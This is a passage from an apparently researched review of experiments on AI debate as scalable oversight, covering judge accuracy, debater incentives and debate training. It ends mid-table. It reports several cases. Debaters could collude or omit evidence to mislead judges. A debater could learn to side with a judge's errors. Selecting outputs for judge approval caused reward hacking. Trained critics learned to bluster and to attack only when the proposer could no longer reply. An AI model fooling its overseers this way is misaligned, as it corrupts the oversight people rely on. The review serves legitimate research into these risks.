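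Khan and colleagues tested the trend on a smaller scale with human judges, using debates by two of the less persuasive debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were less accurate than in any of the batches with GPT-4 debaters. This fits the trend, but the test included too few debaters to show how accuracy changes at levels of persuasiveness in between.

Taking the majority verdict from a GPT-4-Turbo judge's repeated readings of the same transcript raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting corrects a judge's random mistakes, but not mistakes it repeats because it has seen only one side's selection of the evidence.

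Radhakrishnan's experiment is the main reason for caution about this trend. It used the same dataset and trained the debaters to be more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly rise as they improved. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because all of Radhakrishnan's debaters came from one model and the judge was learning too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later reported that training debaters to win did raise accuracy. Accuracy therefore seems to rise with persuasiveness in some set-ups, but hiding the story from the judge doesn't guarantee that it will.

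### Why the true side may win

One likely reason is that the judge can rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues' program checks only text that debaters put in special tags, so anything in ordinary quotation marks counts as unverified. The program ignores punctuation and capital letters when it searches the story.

The program's labels are useful only if judges pay attention to them, and at first the language-model judges didn't. The team tested this by changing the labels in finished debates. With an early version of the instructions, marking the true side's quotations as unverified did not change accuracy. After the team rewrote the instructions, the same change lowered accuracy, while marking the false side's quotations as unverified kept it high. Judges did worse in both debate and consultancy when the team removed the quotations and left only the arguments. Human judges seem to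 have relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

The program can detect invented sentences but not omissions. In the story of Tamsin's water recycler, a consultant might deny that anyone else took the water, and the judge couldn't tell whether the story has no passage to the contrary or the consultant is hiding one. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and improves its chances of winning by quoting the passage about the cook.

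The debates that went wrong fit this explanation. In 67% of them, the debater with the true answer chose its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have proved its case or disproved its opponent's. In 26%, it failed to respond properly to its opponent's arguments.

Rebuttal may matter less than one would expect. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as accurately after one or two rounds as after three or more, and the debaters write their first-round arguments without seeing each other's. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments. For model judges, much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from seeing evidence selected by two debaters with opposite aims. The amount of evidence alone does not explain the benefit. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debaters than with human consultants, although the debaters revealed an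 average of 3.5% of the story and the consultants 5.8%.

The choice of questions also favours the debater arguing for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and judged unambiguous. Each story therefore contains enough evidence to convince a careful reader, and this debater only has to find it. Even among these questions, 26% of the debates that judges got wrong involved an answer that was difficult to support with quotations. The advantage might be smaller on questions where the evidence is scattered, ambiguous or missing.

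### Is a hidden text like superior ability?

Giving the judge the story would settle these questions. A supervisor has no such shortcut when an AI system reasons better than they do, so critics can fairly say that hiding a text simulates the wrong problem.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are weaker only in access to information. They had already tried other arrangements, without much success. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting a single model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Stronger GPT-4 debaters didn't help a Claude 2 judge either, and the team suspected that this judge was too weak to weigh the arguments. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Debate worked on QuALITY after failing on several other tasks, so the QuALITY results shouldn't be taken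 as typical.

Hidden information is still worth studying. Language models learn from far more text than any supervisor could read, and Michael and colleagues chose their set-up partly to imitate cases where the systems being judged know much more than the judge. A person reviewing an AI system's work might face thousands of pages of records and have to rely on what two debaters choose to quote. Judges could usually reach the right answer after seeing less than a twentieth of the story, which is encouraging.

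But the stories in that experiment averaged only about 6,300 tokens, and debaters could see a whole story at once. They might not find the decisive passage as reliably in a library. Much expert knowledge also isn't written down in a passage that debaters could quote. Michael and colleagues mention intuition built up over many cases, and patterns too complex to explain briefly. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters might use simulators as evidence in mathematics and experimental data in physics, but their experiments tested neither.

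The objection seems too strong about gaps in knowledge, because the experiments are fairly good evidence that debate can help a judge supervise someone who has read more. It seems right about gaps in reasoning ability, since the experiments give much less reason to expect debate to help a judge supervise someone who reasons better.

### What the debaters were told to do

In all these studies, the experimenters gave the two debaters opposite answers and a reason to win. The writers in the 2022 studies earned bonuses when judges chose their side, and in the two-turn study the bonus was larger for getting a wrong answer accepted than a right one. Michael and colleagues ranked their human debaters on leaderboards. Radhakrishnan's debaters could not respond to each other, so only their assigned answers and rewards made them opponents.

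Khan and colleagues gave their debaters the most explicitly adversarial instructions. They told each model, "Your goal is to persuade the judge that your answer is correct." Before showing the model the story, they inserted a prewritten reply in its name, promising to argue for its own answer and against the other. In the second round, the model had to list the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument and choose quotations to disprove it. In the third, it had to answer the opponent's criticisms. They also told the model that the judge would give credit for exposing misleading quotations. Where the judge could ask questions, they added that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

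The models still sometimes conceded, especially when a critic had pointed out weaknesses they couldn't fix. The ready-made reply was partly meant to prevent this. When the team reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, models conceded on another 3% of the questions. If such a change can make a model abandon its side, instructing it to oppose the other debater may not reliably make it do so.

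Rewards for winning also led the debater with the correct answer to lie deliberately in at least one of the human debates, because they thought it would help them win. But judges generally turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, even though Michael and colleagues had not told them to penalise lying heavily.

Each debater's score in that experiment was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. If the judge ended at 50%, both debaters scored −1, for a total of −2. If the judge ended at 95% for one side, the winner scored −0.07 and the loser −4.32, for a total of −4.40. Within a single debate, each debater still gained only by moving the judge towards their own answer. But two people who alternated sides over many debates could both have averaged higher scores by agreeing to leave the judge undecided than by competing and winning half each. The software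 hid the participants' identities until after the debate, which would have made such a deal difficult to arrange. Apart from the preference-model score, Radhakrishnan's rewards left no room for such a deal, because the two debaters' rewards from the judge always added up to zero.

The experiments measure how well judges do on the assumption that debaters oppose each other. This assumption matters most for omitted evidence. If both debaters had reasons to leave out the passage about the cook, the judge would never learn of it, even if every quotation passed the program's check. Radhakrishnan's next steps for Anthropic's research included a test of this general kind, in which researchers would assume that the models are already scheming against their overseers and find out whether debate still works.

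## Experiments in which the judge sees what the debaters see

In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters know more than the judge. Researchers also test debate when the debaters' advantage is in reasoning, by giving the judge the same material as the debaters and choosing debaters that are better at the task.

This is a harder test for debate, partly because the judge loses its most dependable help, a program that can confirm that a quotation appears in a story. Nothing in these experiments confirms that a step in a proof is valid, so the judge must check it with the same limited ability that made it need help.

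The judge also has more to lose. Without the story, a judge starts at about 50%, and even a misleading debate can't make it much worse. A judge that sees everything may already be right most of the time, and a debate can talk it out of correct answers. Suppose the judge is right on a share u of the questions beforehand, and that after the debate it corrects a share c of its wrong answers but abandons a share s of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

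u(1 − s) + (1 − u)c.

Debate helps only if (1 − u) × c is greater than u × s. When u is 50%, c just has to be larger than s. When u is 85%, c has to be more than about 5.7 times as large as s.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad comparison. They turned nine existing benchmarks into two-option questions and sampled 128 from each. On three tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On five text-only tasks, the judge saw the same material as the debaters: general knowledge at school and college level, questions that invite common misconceptions, grade-school mathematics, artificial logic puzzles and very hard science questions. The last task combined text with images that everyone could see.

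The wrong options had to be plausible. For the mathematics task, a model wrote many short programs to solve each problem, and the researchers paired one that gave the right result with one that didn't. For the logic puzzles, they took a valid chain of reasoning and negated its statements.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in every debate and consultancy. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 itself. Gemma 7B was the weakest, and GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were about equal. On the text-only tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate compared much less favourably with a judge answering alone.

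| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone (text-only tasks) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Only the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are good tests of supervision by a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. One of the two weaker judges gained from debate, but a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence in a study with this many comparisons. On the image questions, which only Pro 1.5 could judge, debate did not differ significantly from having the judge answer alone.

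Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, and probably give them little practice at judging arguments. But showing the judge up to six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either did nothing or made it less accurate. The researchers guess that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters.

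Cutting the debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. This result fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, in which the judge learns about the passport from one reply and about the expedited service from the next. If one round works as well as three, the judges were probably not following that kind of exchange.

Some questions were also ambiguous, and the debater defending the false answer interpreted them in a way that suited its case. Kenton and colleagues found this in six of the 12 debates they read about common misconceptions in which Pro 1.5 had chosen the wrong answer.

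To measure the effect of debater strength, they ran 512 one-round debates between five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 with best-of-four selection. On tasks with a hidden article, judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness, though less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the text-only tasks, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracies were close together. Pro 1.5 was the main judge, so no debater came from a stronger model than the judge, but the results were similar when the weaker Pro 1.0 judged.

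A small independent replication on grade-school mathematics had similar results. It used 100 questions with generated wrong answers and worked solutions, seven debaters, and four judges ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Judges did slightly better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than alone, and their accuracy did not rise with the debaters' persuasiveness. Judges also seemed to favour debaters like themselves. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a debater. Kenton and colleagues had noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Persuasiveness ratings may therefore partly measure how closely a debater resembles its judge.

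### When debaters choose their own side

In Kenton and colleagues' open conditions, a model argues for the answer it gave when asked directly. These conditions provide the most direct evidence from 2024 on what a reward for winning encourages. If the judge accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones, the reward encourages the model to choose the right answer.

In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A consultant rewarded for acceptance would gain almost nothing by being right. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected slightly more of the right ones.

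Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In the text-only tasks, 84% of the model's choices were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers whether they are right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10, or 77%. Suppose that in debate it accepts 83% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.50, or 78%. The judge is almost equally accurate in both settings, but being right raises the debater's chance of winning by 33 percentage points and doesn't change the consultant's.

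In the experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy on the text-only tasks, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. When the article was hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate in open consultancy, because trusting a consultant that is right 88% of the time works well. Kenton and colleagues still think that catching the stronger model's errors matters most for training, because rewarding an undetected error reinforces it. That is a good reason to prefer open debate, even where it makes judges somewhat less accurate.

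The model answered those questions without being told that it would have to persuade anyone. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) added the pressure to persuade. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times, with different wordings, and kept the 145 on which each model gave a consistent answer. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs, but acknowledged that the method was relatively weak.

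Next, they told a model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge who would probably disagree with its belief, and let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when the researchers left out the description. A debater that chooses sides this way will defend the truth only when it expects the judge to like it. The goal came from a prompt, so the result doesn't show what a trained debater would do, but a reward for winning would favour the same choice.

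The same models then argued both sides of every question before Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to judge objectively. All four had higher Elo ratings when defending what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a debater assigned a false answer is at a disadvantage if it knows the answer is false. But when two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the debater assigned the true answer would be at a disadvantage instead.

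The debaters may argue well for positions they don't believe, and lose because the judge doesn't believe them either. The judge, Haiku, picked the same side in 78% to 86% of its verdicts on a given question, whoever was arguing, so its own opinions probably decided many debates. If Haiku shared the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for assistants with similar training, the sides they believed in would have won more often even without better arguments. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and generally preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs, rating them as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's opinions were any good.

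### A better critic and a judge that checks

The 2026 experiments of Elasky and colleagues are more encouraging. Their weaker judge decided whether a proposer's solution was correct after reading a critic's view of it. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles, where a test or a hidden answer determines who was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

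They scored the judge by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. The F1 score for the "incorrect" label combines the share of solutions labelled incorrect that really are incorrect with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" labels, so it penalises a judge that approves everything. On the grid puzzles, a judge that always approved Claude Opus 4.6's solutions would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100.

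Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. The low end comes from the larger Qwen pair, which gained 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the scores with the main prompts. Qwen and gpt-oss are families of openly available models.

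| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
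| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The "solution only" column matters most because it shows how the judge performs without any arguments. In the top three rows, debate beats it by 15 to 19 points, the kind of gain over an unaided judge that Kenton and colleagues had hoped for but not found. The mathematics rows also show why consultancy can be a misleading baseline. With the gpt-oss pair, debate beats consultancy by more than 6 points, but only because the proposer's defence of its own solution made the judge perform worse.

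Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who reads only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairings on code where debate failed, the critic had no meaningful advantage over the judge. The debaters in all five original pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that ability alone isn't enough.

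The team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether judges checked anything. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, that judge tended to summarise what each side had claimed.

However, a second opinion from a better model can help even a judge that does little checking, and some of the figures suggest that this happened. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference arises because critics are more often wrong on hard questions. But the team concluded that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's greater ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". That is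 hard to reconcile with a judge that checks nearly every claim, unless its checks tend to repeat the critic's mistakes. The two models in every pairing came from the same developer, and models from the same family may well make the same mistakes.

The evidence for the two conditions is also thin. The original study had only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two, and the successful pairings were the most capable ones. The team presents the rule as a hypothesis and suggests that developers measure the gap between critic and judge on their own tasks before relying on debate.

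In the successful pairings, the judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. This is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution reinforces the mistake. As in Kenton and colleagues' debates, further rounds added nothing. The judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

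The "debate" in these experiments is less of a contest than the word suggests, because the critic may agree with the proposer and gets no reward for winning. One reader of the post called the method a scaffolded grader, meaning ordinary grading with extra steps, and argued that tests of oversight need an adversarial setting. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial. They measured roughly the value of a sincere second opinion. A critic rewarded for beating the proposer might also object to correct solutions, and the judge would then have to tell real flaws from invented ones.

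The team plans to train models with a reward that depends on the judge's verdict when the two debaters disagree. When they agree, the reward is zero if their solution is right and negative for both if it is wrong. Tests can identify these shared mistakes in code and mathematics, but on the questions debate is meant for, only the judge could identify them, without help from either debater.

### People and weaker models as judges

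The earlier studies in this section used only models as judges. For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used 507 people recruited online and eight models. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research. A judge who believes supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the correct general belief on their topic and half with the wrong one.

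Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and had no source text hidden from the judges. Each human judge chose an answer, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Language models also judged the same debates, at first without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
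| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their judgements but offers no comparable benefit to weaker models. The human result is less certain than it looks. The reported percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debates and 53 afterwards. Because the group started below chance, some of its gain could have come from people changing their minds at random. People who questioned a consultant ended at 48.8%, about 9 points below the debate group, but with groups of this size that difference could easily be luck.

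Comparing the models with people is also difficult because most of the models could already answer these questions before the debates, so their accuracy had little room to rise and much room to fall. After the debates, they were still far more accurate than the people, apart from Gemma. A reward based on GPT-5.2's verdicts would give the true side an average advantage of 0.81, against 0.15 with the human judges. But about 0.70 of that 0.81 was there before anyone argued. It came from the model's existing knowledge and would be missing on a question that knowledge didn't cover.

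To simulate ignorance, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. When the judges were given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures may mainly reflect instruction-following, since a model told to believe something false complies by ignoring a good argument. They are still a reason for caution about judges that firmly hold a false belief from training.

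The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources, so there was some information gap. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. For judges with mainstream views on the disease, c and s can be calculated from the published figures. Those who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often, in 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies. Those who started out right abandoned the correct answer in 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. The opponent therefore helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from being persuaded of a falsehood.

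Among judges with sceptical views, debate had a smaller and statistically insignificant advantage over consultancy. Unlike Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues found that people and a standard AI judge performed about equally well after debates, with the AI judge scoring 69.8%. AI judges told to imitate particular people scored 78.5%. So whether debate helps people more than models seems to depend on the topic, the models and how much each judge knew beforehand.

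Human judges in the 2026 study did better in groups. When small groups voted after reading debates, their accuracy was 62.5%, up from 43.1% before reading them. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion could make judgments worse. In three-judge panels of this kind, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

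### When something other than truth wins

Judges who reward the truth on average may also reward rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the value of rhetoric directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: making them longer, adding jargon, adding logical fallacies, or repeating early information to anchor the judge. Either side could receive the rewrite. This produced 68 debates, including the four originals, and 369 people each judged one.

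The rewrites raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The 30% of judges who identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. If the two speaking orders were about equally common, overall accuracy was about 52%, and accusing the real culprit raised a debater's chance of winning by only about 4 points, roughly half as much as the rhetoric did.

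These numbers probably overstate the weakness of debate. Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the added fallacies. The judges had not read the stories, and no program verified the debaters' claims.

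The apparent advantage of speaking first is also doubtful, because the speaking order was fixed for each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second.

Among the judges in Liu and colleagues' study who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The successful judges on code and grid puzzles could likewise test a claim, by running through a counterexample or comparing a rule with the grid. Debate seems to reward truth when the debaters' claims lead the judge to something it can check, and the judge checks it. Otherwise the verdict depends more on the judge's prior beliefs, the style of the arguments, or trust in the more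 capable model.

A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to learn which kind of judge it faces on each question. If the judge is usually right already, agreeing with it will look like honesty except on the questions the judge gets wrong. With the Claude Sonnet 4 judges that had a false belief, the true side won only 8% of debates, so the debater defending the falsehood would have earned 0.84 more on average. A debater trained with a judge like that could learn to argue for the truth on most questions and for the judge's mistakes on the rest.

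## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Several groups have trained models by rewarding them for winning debates on thousands of questions. In the 2026 experiments, the proposer also chooses its own answer, so the reward can affect which answer it gives as well as how well it argues.

### One training step

In the 2026 runs of Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. A training step goes roughly as follows:

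1. As proposer, the model reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. As critic, the same model reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model whose weights never change, reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's turn receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's turn receives 1 − r.
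5. The learning algorithm makes well-rewarded turns more likely and badly rewarded turns less likely, and both roles' changes go into the same weights.

To tell which turns did well, the program picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several versions. Suppose it samples four critiques of one solution, and the judge then gives the proposer 6, 4, 7 and 3 of its eight votes. Each critique's score is the share of votes the proposer didn't get, so the scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.625, with an average of 0.375. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm is proprietary, but a common method subtracts the average from each score, which makes the second and fourth critiques more likely and the other two less likely.

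The algorithm credits each turn only with its own side's reward. If it credited the model with both sides' rewards, the total would be 1 no matter what either side wrote, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

The researchers have an answer key, but in the debate runs they use it only to measure the results, not to train the debaters. After training, they would keep only the proposer's first turn and discard the rest of the debate. In their post on the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's solutions improve.

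### Training debaters on hidden stories

Anthropic tried to train debaters in 2023 and found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate. In their debates about QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read, each debater argued an assigned side in two speeches.

The team started by improving the judge. GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities, and it agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. So the team fine-tuned it on human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They never trained it on transcripts from the new debaters.

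The debater, a version of Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The team then trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. To make the pairs, a program had the debater write two speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate from both. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side across all the endings that followed from that speech.

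Suppose one opening speech leads to endings in which the judge has 70% and 50% confidence in the debater's answer, and the other leads to 40% and 30%. Their scores are 0.60 and 0.35. The standard method would record only that the first speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues turned the difference into a target:

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.60 − 0.35))) ≈ 0.85

Training then adjusts the debater until its preference for the first speech, relative to the model it started from, is close to 85%. When the judge finds two speeches almost equally convincing, the target is near 50%, so the model learns little from small, possibly accidental differences.

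Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. On 433 test questions, the debater's estimated win rate against other saved versions rose from 31% after imitation to 67% after full training. Judge accuracy in debates between copies rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

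Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain for such a large change in skill. The fully trained debater beat the imitation-only version in 82.5% of debates, a difference of about 270 Elo points. Judge accuracy averaged 77%, so it probably rose from about 75% to 79%, which would widen the gap between the true and false sides by only about 40 Elo points. Most of what the debater learned must have helped both sides. That isn't surprising, since half of the training pairs came from debates in which it defended a false answer.

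The trained debater still seems to have learned fairly good habits. It quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the imitation-only version. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When the team added an untrained GPT-4o as a second judge, the two judges' win rates for the debaters had a correlation of 0.98, against 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge. The debaters' higher correlation is encouraging, though both judges came from OpenAI and might share weaknesses.

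Arnesen and colleagues also looked for the source of debate's advantage over consultancy. They had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge either assessed them separately and averaged the results or read them side by side.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
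| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttal, were as accurate as debates with two speeches per side. So rewarding debaters for winning made them better at finding evidence, but there is little sign in the experiment that it made them useful critics of each other.

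### Searching instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, used best-of-N to estimate what training would produce. Khan and colleagues had selected arguments by testing them against a dummy reply, but the group built the whole tree of a short debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the main judge.

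The program works backwards through this tree. It first finds how well each solution does after the critic's most damaging critique, and then has the proposer pick the solution that does best. Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being correct when it reads A alone, and 20% after the most damaging critique. For solution B, the figures are 70% and 60%. The proposer would submit A if it faced only the judge, but it submits B if it expects a strong critic. If A has a bug and B doesn't, the critic has made the proposer more accurate.

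The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems, grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. With no critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming problems accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Adding a critic stopped the reward hacking on the programming problems. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs.

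Proposer accuracy was about the same whether the critic gave an ordinary critique or the most damaging of ten. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. These results suggest that the critic helps mainly by giving the judge more information, and that selecting critiques to win matters much less. But the samples were small, the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, and Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open.

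One of the group's examples also shows that a critique can win with a false claim. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps it takes to visit every point in a network. An ordinary critique tried a simple case, three points in a line starting from the middle, and calculated 6, as the formula predicted. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tried the same case and asserted that the answer was 4, and the judge put the chance at zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program, even though the winning critique had miscalculated.

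### Better solutions from a worse judge

In actual training, critics have gone much further than bad arithmetic. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during debate training. It ended higher than with training against the judge alone, but lower than with training on verified rewards, where a program checks each final answer against the answer key.

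Meanwhile the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which reward the critic only for getting solutions rejected and give it the last word.

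A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that is becoming less reliable. Suppose that early in training the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and that after the critic learns to bluster, it accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The proposer now loses most of the time, but a correct solution still earns an average of 0.30 more reward than a wrong one. The algorithm compares solutions to the same problem, so only this difference matters. Arcadia Alignment similarly says of its own results that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

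This has a limit, because if the critic could get every solution rejected, correct and wrong solutions would both earn zero and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. The curves Wells and colleagues published came from one random seed on one dataset, so they are better evidence that this pattern can occur than of how long it would last.

### A longer run against a weaker judge

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the largest test so far of whether debate prevents reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

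| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
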